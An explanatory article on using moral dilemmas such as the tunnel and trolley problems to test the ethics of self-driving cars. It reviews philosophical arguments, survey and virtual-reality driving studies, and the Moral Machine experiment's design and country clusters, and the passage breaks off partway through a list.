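# Testing the ethics of autonomous vehicles and robots with dilemmas that put occupants and bystanders at risk

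## What a dilemma test consists of

A dilemma test examines the ethics of machines that move among people, especially self-driving cars. The tester describes a situation in which every option harms or endangers somebody and people disagree about which option is right. The tester then asks what the machine should do, or lets the machine act, and compares the answer or action with some standard. The conflict is usually between an occupant, who is inside the vehicle making the decision, and a bystander, who is anyone outside it whom the decision may harm, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a person in another car. Newspapers began covering such cases around 2015, and millions of people have since answered the Moral Machine, a survey built from them.

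Jason Millar, a philosopher who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, gave one of the subject's best-known examples in *An ethical dilemma* (2014), an article on the robotics news site Robohub. A driverless car is carrying its user along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child runs out in front of the entrance, trips, and falls in the middle of the lane. The car can go straight on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its user. Millar called this the tunnel problem.

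This small case has all but one of the parts that a dilemma test needs. It has a set of two options, and Millar rules out braking in time by leaving it off the list. The people at risk are one child and one occupant. The case also supplies information, namely that each option is certain to kill one of them and that the child tripped. Millar gives no speed, no age for the occupant and no hint of whether anybody was careless. Such details are easy to overlook. When Robohub polled its readers on the case later that month, the wording included a new sentence saying that the occupant was the car's only passenger, which rules out a second death against the wall.

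The next part of the test is the question. Millar's article contains three: how the car should react, what you would decide if you were in it, and who should make the decision. A person's answers can point in different directions without contradiction. For example, someone may be willing to die for the child and still think that a manufacturer has no right to force that sacrifice on a customer.

The remaining part is the standard against which the tester compares the answer: a moral theory's verdict, a body of human judgements or an official rule. Millar supplied none, because he held that the case has no obviously correct answer. Without a standard, the poll could measure how readers' answers were divided but not whether any of them was right. The Open Roboethics initiative, the think tank that ran the poll, reported the results in Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who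 should die* (2014). Of just over 110 readers, 64% wanted the car to go straight on and 36% wanted it to swerve. Nearly half called the question easy, and they were split about evenly between the two choices, so the disagreement did not come from hesitation. The respondents were readers who chose to take part, 93 of them men and 20 women, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public at large thinks.

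There is no agreement on whether a standard exists for such a case. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp, replying to Millar in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, suggested that there may be a right answer which nobody yet knows, and sketched an argument for one. If an ordinary driver faced the same choice, some people would say that she kills the child unjustly by driving on, and others would say that she may protect herself, but hardly anyone would say that she does wrong by steering into the wall. Crisp's argument is that swerving is therefore the choice least likely to be wrong, so other things being equal, the driverless car should swerve too. A reader who commented on the post objected that people approve of the driver's sacrifice because she makes it herself, and that few would approve in the same way of a sacrifice that someone else forces on her. This objection seriously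 weakens Crisp's argument, which depends on near-unanimity about the driver, because there is no such unanimity about the car.

### From the runaway tram to the tunnel

This kind of dilemma is much older than driverless cars. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) compared two stories to examine the doctrine that a person may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track where five men are working to one where a single man is working. In the second, rioters hold five hostages, and a judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both stories, one death would save five, yet people readily approve of the steering and are appalled by the framing.

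According to the doctrine of double effect, the cases differ because the judge intends a death, while the driver only foresees one. Foot preferred another explanation. The driver has a duty not to injure the five and a duty not to injure the one, cannot keep both, and so should do the least injury possible. The judge would be injuring one man to aid others, and the duty to give aid is weaker than the duty not to injure.

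Foot remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, because he might find a foothold in the side of the tunnel and cling on as the tram went by. She set this uncertainty aside to see whether the difference between aiming at a harm and foreseeing it matters in itself.

In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) changed the tram to a trolley and built a series of variants, each of which tests a particular principle. One variant tests the principle that killing one person is worse than letting five die, which would explain why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. In this variant, the trolley's driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing next to a switch. If she does nothing, she kills nobody and only lets five die. Thomson thinks that she may still turn the trolley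 onto the one person, so the principle is false.

Perhaps Kant's ban on treating a person as a means only explains the difference. The surgeon needs the visitor's body, whereas the passer-by could save the five even if the side track were empty. Thomson replies with a case in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley stops short of them only because it hits the one man, who is very heavy. The passer-by now does need him, and Thomson cannot believe that a bit of extra track makes a major moral difference. She proposes instead that a person may shift an existing threat from more people onto fewer, provided that the means of shifting it do not themselves infringe a right of the one. This fits a further case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Everybody she asked thought this wrong, and on her account it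 is wrong because pushing him off the bridge infringes his rights, whatever happens next.

Foot and Thomson used people's verdicts on these cases as evidence for or against moral principles, and neither proposed using the cases to grade anyone. A tester who grades a machine does the reverse, taking a standard as settled and judging the machine's verdict against it. The cases are good for probing principles, but that is no reason to think they can grade anyone, and some researchers deny that dilemmas can do so at all.

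### What changes when a car decides

A tram driver decides on the spot, whereas a car at the tunnel carries out a decision its programmers made long before, without the pressure of the moment. Their choice about one child is in effect a policy for every vehicle that runs the same software.

Millar was troubled that the occupant may have had no part in that decision. He argued that for the occupant, the tunnel problem is an end-of-life decision, and medicine leaves such decisions to the patient. A designer who decides for every customer is paternalistic, like a doctor who treats people without their consent. Millar would therefore let users choose some of the car's responses, but only in the more serious cases, because asking about everything would create unreasonable barriers to building the car. Readers polled by Robohub leaned towards his view, with 44% wanting the passenger to decide,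 33% lawmakers, and only 12% manufacturers or designers.

The medical analogy is flawed, however, because a cancer patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, whereas the child at the tunnel has as much at stake as the occupant and gets no say. A comment under Crisp's post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre blog offers a closer comparison, in which two patients are waiting for the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who receives it.

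Another difference is that Thomson's passer-by stands safely beside the track, while the car's occupant is one of the two people who may die. Occupants are often also the buyers, so a rule that sacrifices them can affect whether anyone will want the car.

In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) sets out further differences between trolley cases and real crashes, some of them from his earlier work with Jilles Smids. The outcomes in a trolley case are certain, whereas a real car has to work with risk, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, and its estimates of both may be poor. The two also differ in how they treat responsibility. Philosophy teachers usually tell students who ask about going to prison to leave the law out of it, but nobody can do that after a real crash. When a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg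 as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, people immediately asked who was responsible.

The people on the trolley tracks are also equally innocent, but people in traffic often are not. Nyholm reports that the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both think someone whose recklessness created the danger may be more liable to bear the harm. Crisp allowed for this in the tunnel problem. He thought the case for driving on becomes much stronger if a person steps out on purpose to make the car swerve. Leaving a detail out of a dilemma, such as who created the danger, can therefore change which answer a standard favours.

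### Moral theories as standards

Machine ethics is the research field that adopted dilemmas from moral philosophy. In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan define it as the design, study and implementation of artificial moral agents, which are computational systems whose decisions or behaviour towards people and other machines have ethical qualities. In much of this work, researchers build a concept from moral philosophy into a small prototype and check how well the prototype implements it. The moral theory is therefore the standard for the test. Most of the theories that matter for crashes belong to one of three families.

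Consequentialists hold that whether an option is right depends only on its outcomes. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, count everyone's welfare equally and favour the option with the greatest total. On this view, five deaths are worse than one, other things being equal, no matter who causes them or how.

According to duty-based (deontological) theories, some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. Such an act may be wrong because it violates a duty the agent owes or a right the victim has. For example, Foot defends a strict duty not to injure, and Thomson holds that saving more lives does not by itself justify infringing a right.

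Contractualists look for principles that everyone affected could accept, or that nobody could reasonably reject. In John Rawls's well-known version, people choose principles without knowing which position they will occupy. In the tunnel case, they would choose a rule for the car without knowing whether they will be the occupant or the child.

A tester who scores answers against one of these theories measures agreement with that theory. A car built to follow utilitarian principles could fail a Kantian's test while working as its designers intended. The tunnel problem adds a further complication because one person dies whichever choice the car makes, so counting deaths doesn't favor either one.

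### Judging an option and acting on it

Testers also need to decide whether the machine has to make a moral judgement or a moral choice. Dennis and colleagues describe a decision as a process in which an agent identifies its options, evaluates each of them, compares them and then takes one. In the tunnel dilemma, the judgement that it is wrong to hit the child evaluates only that option, and swerving might be wrong as well. The judgement that swerving is the lesser wrong compares the two. The machine makes a moral choice when it takes one of the options, for example by turning the wheel.

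Their own illustration is a chatbot that a user asks for pornographic images of a former partner. The chatbot makes a judgement when it retrieves the information that creating such images is wrong, and a decision when it refuses although it could produce them. A system that condemns the images in words and then supplies them would pass a test of judgement and fail a test of choice. Most ethical benchmarks for language models, the systems behind such chatbots, have concentrated on judgement. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases together with a measure of performance, which allows people to compare systems.)

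A written dilemma also skips the beginning of the sequence, because it states the options and identifies the thing in the road as a child. A real car would have to work out both from its sensors.

It also matters whose action is being judged. Dennis and colleagues discuss a case from Atkinson and Bench-Capon in which Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, could save his life by breaking into Carla's house and taking hers. A machine that answers this dilemma is advising Hal, who would be the one to break in. The right act for a person may not be the right act for a machine in the same circumstances, so a machine that advises people well won't necessarily make the right choices when it drives. Crisp made a similar distinction about the tunnel case, where the question is how to program the car, not what its user ought to do.

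### Construct and external validity

Two terms from testing theory help in judging the results of a dilemma test. Construct validity is whether a test measures what people say it measures. External validity is whether its results hold outside the test, which for cars means in real traffic. If candidates for a driving licence can pass the theory exam by memorising the answer sheet, the exam measures memory and has poor construct validity as a test of road knowledge. If they know the rules and follow them on a quiet practice course but not in the rush hour, their results on the course lack external validity.

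In the tunnel problem, a reader who has the car hit the child rather than swerve may be protecting herself, may think the child caused the danger, or may want cars to stay in their lane. The answer is the same each time, so a tester who records it as selfishness will be wrong about at least some readers. The Open Roboethics initiative sensibly asked for reasons separately in its poll.

Two of the philosophers whom Nyholm discusses doubt that a car would ever use a programmed answer to such a crash in real traffic. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car moving too fast to avoid a crash will also be moving too fast to make a meaningful choice. Rebecca Davnall argues that when something is inside the braking distance of a car in working order, braking hard is always safer than swerving. Geoff Keeling replies that the cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics, which is useful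 even though it does not describe every actual gas. They help people clarify their priorities, however rarely they occur. This is a fair defence of the tunnel problem as an aid to thought, which is how Foot and Thomson used their trams. But it gives no reason to expect that a car which answers well will drive well, and anyone who wants to treat the answers as a score needs separate evidence.

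## Would people sacrifice the passenger? Surveys and driving simulators

The tunnel problem is a choice between one life and another. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) varied the number of lives at stake. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, and *Science* published the results in 2016. Between 182 and 451 people answered each survey. All were US residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and were paid 25 cents. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an easy question about the traffic scene they had just read, typically a tenth of the sample. They acknowledge that Mechanical Turk respondents do not necessarily represent the American public.

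In the first survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one occupant than to kill ten pedestrians. The same people rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the occupant at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and their median answer was 85. They were less sure that manufacturers would program cars to minimise casualties, with 67% expecting it.

The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred. Average approval was 23% when the sacrifice would save only one, compared with the 36% of Robohub's readers who chose the wall in the tunnel problem. Approval rose with the number saved, and the preference for sacrifice was already strong when it would save five. In the third survey, respondents imagined someone else in the car with them. They rated the sacrifice as less moral when that person was a family member, but the average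 rating was still above the midpoint of the scale.

Bonnefon and colleagues then asked these respondents how likely they would be to buy each car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its occupants, even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for a car that minimised casualties.

The fourth survey helps to explain the drop. Respondents divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, according to how moral each was, how comfortable they would be with other people's cars using it, and how likely they would be to buy it. An algorithm that killed its own occupant to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for likelihood of buying. An algorithm that killed one pedestrian to save ten scored significantly higher on likelihood of buying, so respondents accepted trading one life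 for ten as long as the one was not in their own car.

### Why it is a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone would be better off if nobody did. Bonnefon and colleagues think that autonomous cars create one. Fewer people would die if every car minimised casualties, but each buyer is safer in a car that puts her first. People praised the cars that minimise casualties, but few would choose one if both kinds were on sale.

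Governments often handle such problems by requiring people to cooperate, for example by making vaccination a condition of starting school. The last two surveys tested whether people would accept a law requiring the passenger's sacrifice. In the fifth, respondents gave the sacrifice a median morality rating of 70, whether a human driver or an algorithm made it. They were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms than of drivers, but average support was below the midpoint in every version. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with one.

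The researchers conclude that regulation might increase deaths overall. If driverless cars prevented many ordinary accidents, a law that made people put off buying them could lead to more deaths than it prevented in rare dilemmas. The reasoning is sound, but the surveys are weak evidence that people would delay buying. Respondents gave their buying intentions just after imagining a crash in which they, and in some versions their child, would die. A real buyer would weigh a very small chance of such a crash against the car's price and general safety record. The researchers themselves say the gap reflects opinion at the start of a new public issue and may not last.

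### The respondent's seat and the clock

Answers to the buying questions suggest that people choose differently once they picture themselves in the car. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies that tested this directly, using pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. In the first, a car had to kill either one pedestrian on a crossing or its one occupant. Respondents imagined being the occupant, the pedestrian or an observer, and had either five or thirty seconds to click on the outcome they thought a car should be programmed to produce.

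Among respondents who imagined being the occupant, 32% chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 23% of those who imagined being the pedestrian. Time pressure made a larger difference. Among hurried respondents, 21.5% chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of unhurried ones.

Part of the time effect may come from how the researchers handled their data. The survey software let people overrun the limit, so Frank and colleagues excluded anyone in the hurried group who took longer than seven seconds and anyone in the unhurried group who took less. This removed almost a quarter of the sample. It also left naturally quick people in the hurried group and naturally slow people in the unhurried group, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

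The seventh study, in a Danish laboratory, avoided this problem. The software enforced the limits, and the researchers excluded nobody. Each of the 128 participants judged 28 dilemmas from all three positions, making 84 decisions. The dilemmas varied in the numbers of people, whether children were present and whether the pedestrians obeyed the traffic lights. The table gives the share of decisions that sacrificed the pedestrians.

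| Imagined position | Under 5 seconds | Under 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 39% | 50% |
| Occupant | 55% | 58% |

Position matters more than time here. Putting people in the occupant's position instead of the pedestrian's adds 15 percentage points when they have a minute and 23 when they have five seconds. Extra time adds 11 points for pedestrians and observers but only 3 for occupants.

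Frank and colleagues interpret the effect of time through dual-process theory, developed by the psychologist Joshua Greene and others. On this theory, fast emotional responses favour rules such as "do not kill", and slower reasoning favours saving the greater number. A choice between one pedestrian and one occupant cannot show which kind of thinking produced the answer, because neither option saves more people. The third study was a better test because it involved two occupants and one pedestrian. With more time, people were more willing to kill the pedestrian to save the two occupants. Among those imagining themselves as the pedestrian, the share who chose this rose from 4% to 60%, though this is a rough estimate because the study had only 286 people spread over six groups.

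Small details of the pictures also had large effects. In the fifth study, the researchers moved the occupant from the front left seat to the back. Among respondents who imagined being the occupant, the share who killed the pedestrian rose from 18% to 45%, even though the car had no steering wheel and the instructions stressed that it drove itself. The most likely reason is that people hold whoever sits in the "driver's" seat partly responsible. In the sixth study, respondents surprised the researchers by being less likely to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed against a red light than one who obeyed the rules. The researchers looked at the drawing again and realised that respondents could have taken the red light to be the car's. When they redrew it for the Danish study, crossing on red more than tripled the odds that respondents would sacrifice the pedestrian.

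In the earlier surveys, only 23% of the Mechanical Turk respondents approved of sacrificing an occupant for one pedestrian, but about three-quarters of the people in the first two studies by Frank and colleagues chose to do so. The Moral Machine's respondents also favoured pedestrians, but only weakly. Reluctance to make the car swerve does not explain the difference, because answers hardly changed when the second study reversed the car's default path. The drawn crossing and the occupant in the driver's seat may explain some of it, but nobody has compared the two formats directly.

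### At the wheel of a virtual car

Survey respondents read about a crash or look at a diagram of one. To find out what people do when they see a crash coming, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues at Osnabrück University in Germany had 105 volunteers drive in a virtual-reality headset (*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, 2017). Most were students or visitors to a philosophy conference. Two obstacles emerged from fog, one in each lane, and the driver used the arrow keys to choose which to hit. The obstacles were objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. The driver was never in danger, so the experiment did not test self-sacrifice. It does show how consistent people's choices are and how simple a rule can reproduce them.

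The rule gives each obstacle one number, *w*, its "value of life". The probability of driving in the left lane, and so of hitting what stands there, is

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−X)), where X = w(right) − w(left) + two small corrections,

one for the lane in which the car started and one for a general liking for the left or right. With four seconds to decide, a boy came out at 2.76 and a man at 2.12. The difference of 0.64 gives the boy a 65.5% chance of being spared when the two meet. This model predicted about 92% of choices. A cruder one, which gave the same value to every single human, did almost as well at 91%.

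That accuracy is less impressive because many of the pairs were easy to predict, such as a person against an object. The model could be wrong in closer cases. For example, it predicted that drivers would slightly favour men over women, but drivers hit the man in four of the five trials that set a man against a woman.

Sütfeld and colleagues also cut the decision time to one second. They estimated the error rate from trials with an empty lane, where nobody would hit the only obstacle on purpose. The error rate rose from 2.8% to 12.0%, and the model's accuracy fell to about 81%.

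Some of the same researchers then put the driver's own life at stake. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2019) analysed the choices of 189 drivers, who had four seconds for each decision. When one adult stood in one lane and two in the other, only 7 of the 189 hit the two. Drivers would also mount a pavement and kill somebody there to save a larger group on the road.

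In the self-sacrifice trials, a road sign warned drivers that the right lane ended at a chasm, and between two and seven adults stood in the left lane. The best fit for the group size at which drivers switched to the chasm was between four and five. The researchers also report that about half the drivers were consistently willing to die for a single pedestrian, which is puzzling because the smallest group in these trials was two. Either way, a large share of drivers chose the chasm to save a small group.

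That willingness is hard to interpret. The car moved at 36 kilometres an hour, and some participants said afterwards that this was too slow to kill anyone. They were therefore choosing between certain death in the chasm and injuries on the road, which would make them less inclined to sacrifice themselves. But no participant was in real danger, which would make them more inclined to do so. Faulhaber and colleagues concede that some of the younger participants may have treated the experiment as a game. A further 15 people had dropped out because of nausea or because they objected to the set-up, and those who objected may have taken it most seriously.

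Other simulator studies have found very different rates of self-sacrifice. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers on the method. In an experiment by Frison and colleagues with 40 people, participants who knew they had no chance of surviving still refused to kill others in slightly more than half of the scenarios. Benvegnù and colleagues observed no self-sacrifice, though they had only 15 participants. Pucci and Gagliardi also list a study by Bergmann and colleagues in which 70% were willing to die for five to seven pedestrians, and treat it as agreeing with the Osnabrück result. It is probably not independent confirmation, because Bergmann's sample was also 189 people and Faulhaber's team credits Bergmann with co-writing a companion study from the same project.

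The choices of hurried drivers are the hardest to interpret. Samuel and colleagues gave 32 people two seconds, in poor visibility, to choose between hitting five pedestrians and hitting one, and only 43% spared the five. But even when the other path was completely clear, only 62.5% avoided the five. The rest had no reason to hit them, so the 43% must reflect slow reactions at least as much as values. The results were different when drivers had more time. In another experiment in the review, 60 drivers on a mountain road had either five or thirty seconds to choose between their own life and one pedestrian's, and those with five seconds sacrificed themselves more often. This agrees with what Frank's team found in surveys.

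More realism does not always change people's choices. Sütfeld and other colleagues later compared written traffic dilemmas with virtual ones and found little difference. In 2024, Salagean and colleagues gave 17 people avatars that looked like them, which raised their heart rates but did not alter their choices. But Francis, Howard and colleagues found a large difference for the footbridge case in *Virtual Morality* (2016). In their first experiment, 20% approved of pushing the man when answering a questionnaire, while 70% pushed him in a simulation.

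Driving in a virtual-reality headset still differs from driving on a road. E. J. Ramirez, whose objections Pucci and Gagliardi summarise, complained that the Osnabrück drivers steered with a keyboard, heard a tone when it was time to decide, and did not know why they were in the car.

### When somebody really gets hurt

Experimenters cannot stage a fatal crash to see whether people do what they said they would. The nearest substitute so far is a painful electric shock to mice. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets brought 192 students one at a time into a room at Ghent University with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The shocks were fake. Another 83 students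 read a description of the same scene and said what they would do.

People were more willing to harm one mouse to spare five when the mice were real. Among those in the room with the mice, 16% chose not to press the button that would do this, compared with 34% of those who only read about the dilemma and said what they would do.

All the students had also rated ten written trolley-style dilemmas. Those who favoured the greater good in these ratings were more likely to say they would press the button in the written mouse case, and their odds of saying so were 2.14 times as high for each additional unit of score. For the decision in the room, the corresponding figure was 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Students who favoured the greater good in the ratings did, however, have fewer doubts and less discomfort about their decision.

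This result needs caution because, on average, the students in the room were 55% sure that no shock would come. Bostyn and colleagues reasonably reply that only 12 were completely certain and that most felt very uncomfortable, but a shock that students only half believe in is still a weaker test than a real one. The ratings also measured moral judgement, whereas the decision about the cages was a moral choice.

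The statistics are also disputed. Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalysed the data and found no significant difference between how well the ratings predicted real choices and how well they predicted hypothetical ones. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, answered that their sample was large enough to have a 97% chance of detecting a link between ratings and real choices as strong as the one in the written version. The two points are compatible, because the experiment makes a strong link unlikely but cannot distinguish a weak link from none. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that the experiment was not the first of its kind, as they had been publishing such comparisons since 2014.

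Bostyn's next experiment, reported with Coenye and colleagues in *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), presented 438 participants with a dilemma involving real shocks to people, a minor physical harm. Bostyn's essay *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* describes three volunteers sitting with electrodes on their wrists, two of whom were about to receive a painful shock. The participant could let it happen or walk up to the third volunteer, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder to redirect the shock to them. Participants' answers to written dilemmas two weeks earlier predicted these choices, but only modestly.

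Then the participants watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. So many reversed their decision that the first choice did not predict the second. Some wanted to spread the pain fairly. Others had reasons that counting victims would not reveal, such as that two people suffering together at least have each other. Because a car's programming is in effect a policy, people who care about fairness over time may not want it to harm the same kind of victim every time, a preference that one-off dilemmas cannot detect.

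The newest evidence is more favourable to hypothetical questions. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the trolley tracks with other participants' one-dollar bonuses, so that a decision could cost somebody money. The 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier, and those answers significantly predicted their new choices. But losing a dollar is far milder than an electric shock, and the decision-makers never met the people who lost the money. The earlier answers may have predicted the new choices because the task was still similar to a questionnaire.

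### Which answer should a machine follow?

Sütfeld and colleagues maintain that a car's decisions should match the ones people make in the same context, because moral judgement varies so much between contexts. In a 2017 commentary on their paper, Keeling objects to inferring that there is good reason to program cars by human judgements from the fact that those judgements depend on context. The inference needs further support, because people may judge differently in every context and be wrong in some of them. Faulhaber and colleagues see the danger of deriving what cars ought to do from what drivers do, but they still offer their results as a basis for an algorithm because the public has to accept the cars. The need for acceptance is a good reason to study public opinion, but it doesn't make that opinion correct.

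If testers use human answers as the standard anyway, they have to say which ones, and some are much worse than others. Drivers' split-second choices are the worst. People forgive a driver's bad choice when she had no time to think, but a programmer who copied it would be building in the mistake without that excuse. Buying intentions are also a poor standard because they mostly reflect people's wish to survive, though they help manufacturers forecast sales.

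Answers given from one position in the scene have a similar defect. Asking for an observer's view doesn't necessarily fix it. When Frank and colleagues pooled their six online studies, observers answered much as occupants did. The researchers suspect that this is because most of their respondents often used cars. Unlike Rawls's choosers, such observers know their own position.

People's judgements are fairly stable when they have time to think, their own life is not at stake, and one option would kill far more people than the other. Most think that one occupant should die rather than ten pedestrians, and many will act on that in a simulator. But a standard based on these judgements would cover only crashes whose outcomes are certain. De Melo and colleagues, in four experiments that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, came closer to what a car would need by varying the probability of injury to the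 driver and to five pedestrians. People became less willing to risk the driver as the danger to the driver grew, and more willing as the danger to the pedestrians grew. They also became more willing to risk the driver when they heard that other people had chosen to, so publishing the majority's answer could enlarge the majority.

People's considered judgements don't yet provide a standard for the tunnel problem, which sets one life against another. Even among respondents who had thirty seconds to think, a majority in every position sacrificed the occupant when Frank's team showed them a picture, while fewer than a quarter of Bonnefon's respondents approved of the same choice.

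## The Moral Machine: forty million answers about who should be spared

The surveys and simulators described so far changed one or two features of a crash at a time. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then joined colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard to vary nine features together. These combine into millions of possible crashes, too many for a paid panel to answer, so the team built a website that people would enjoy and want to share. The Moral Machine opened in June 2016 and went viral. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported on 40 million decisions made by about 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories.

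### How the website builds a crash

In every case, a self-driving car's brakes have suddenly failed. One picture shows what happens if the car stays on course, and another shows what happens if it swerves. Each outcome kills everybody in one group and spares everybody in the other. The user answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the pictures.

Each group has one to five characters, drawn from twenty types. The types include men, women, boys, girls, elderly people, babies in pushchairs, pregnant women, doctors, athletes, executives, large people, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats.

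The cases come in sessions of thirteen. One case in each session is completely random. The other twelve consist of two cases for each of six contrasts, which Awad and colleagues built as follows:

- **Species:** pets face the same number of humans.
- **Gender:** each female character faces her male counterpart, so a female doctor faces a male doctor.
- **Age:** each younger character faces an older one of the same sex.
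- **Fitness:** large people, ordinary adults and athletes face fitter or less fit characters of the same sex.
- **Social status:** homeless people and criminals rank lowest, ordinary men and women come next, and executives, doctors and pregnant women rank highest.
- **Number:** both sides start with identical groups, and one side then gets between one and four extra characters.

The software then sets three more factors at random. The first is which group dies if the car does nothing (two possibilities). The second is whether both groups are pedestrians or one is in the car, and if so which one (three possibilities). Passengers who die are killed when the car hits a concrete barrier. The third is whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, crossing illegally or crossing where there is no signal (three possibilities).

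The six contrasts allow 1,421,927 pairs of groups. Multiplying by 2 × 3 × 3 gives 25,594,686 cases. More than four-fifths of these are number cases, but every session contains two cases of each kind, so number cases do not displace the others.

*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can simulate human answers, describes one of these cases in words. A woman, a boy and a girl are on the crossing ahead, and a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman are in the car. A user who makes the car swerve may want to spare the younger group, or to spare pedestrians whatever their age. A user who keeps it on course may want to protect the passengers, or may just dislike making the car swerve. Researchers can't tell these motives apart from one click, but they can estimate the effect of each feature from millions of clicks on cases that combine the features differently.

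### From clicks to an average effect

The method for doing this is conjoint analysis, which varies many features at once and estimates how much each one sways the choice. Its main result is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the change in the probability of being spared when one feature changes, averaged over all the others. For age, it is

AMCE(age) = Σ [P(spared | young, *r*) − P(spared | old, *r*)] × P(*r*),

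where *r* is one combination of the other features, such as pedestrians who are crossing legally and will die if the car stays on course. The sum runs over all such combinations, and P(*r*) is the weight that each one receives. Suppose there were only two combinations, equally common, and the gap between young and old was 0.60 in one and 0.38 in the other. The AMCE would then be 0.49.

Awad and colleagues found an AMCE of 0.49 for age, which means that the probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. Each age case set a younger group against an older one, and exactly one group survived, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. They are therefore about 0.745 and 0.255, which means respondents spared the younger group in roughly three cases out of four. An AMCE of 0 would mean that age made no difference on average, and an AMCE of 1 would mean that everybody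 always spared the young.

The estimates hardly depended on whether a case came first or last in its session, whether an outcome appeared on the left or the right, or whether people used a phone or a computer. Effects were larger among people who clicked a button to read a description of the characters. Some of those who didn't read it probably did not recognise everyone in the pictures, so the published effects may be slightly too small.

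### Which features mattered most

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine values. The last column of the table shows each value converted into the share of cases in which respondents chose the favoured side, using the same arithmetic as for age.

| Preference | AMCE | Share of cases (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
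| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over large people | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Among the factors tested, whether people were in the car or on the road was the second-weakest predictor of whom respondents would spare, and it had very little predictive value.

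People do care whether the person spared is a passenger or a pedestrian. The two groups in a Moral Machine case nearly always differ in some more striking way, such as age or number, so respondents rarely had to choose between a passenger and a pedestrian who were otherwise alike. When Frank's team presented exactly that choice, about three-quarters of people spared the pedestrian, which would be an AMCE of about 0.5.

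Awad and colleagues knew that their mix of cases affected the ranking. They later added a few cases in which similar groups faced each other, but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these cases equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, fitness, gender and status, and increase the effects of swerving, of crossing legally and of being a passenger or a pedestrian. A different set of cases could therefore change the ranking.

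The Moral Machine also gave users no instruction to imagine themselves in the scene. Frank's team found that people tend to protect whichever party they imagine being, and *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports the same pattern. The average of 0.10 may therefore mix answers from people who pictured themselves in the car with answers from people who pictured themselves on the crossing.

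The researchers used the random cases with one character alone on one side to compare each character's chances of being spared with those of an ordinary adult. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman had the best chances, with the girl's probability of survival 0.15 higher than an adult's. The cat had the worst chances, followed by the criminal, who ranked below the dog.

Almost half a million users also answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences. Men and women both spared women more often, for example, though the preference was stronger among women.

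### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine AMCEs separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They then used a clustering algorithm, which starts with every country on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The result has three large clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other countries of the Far East, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
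- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories that France once governed.

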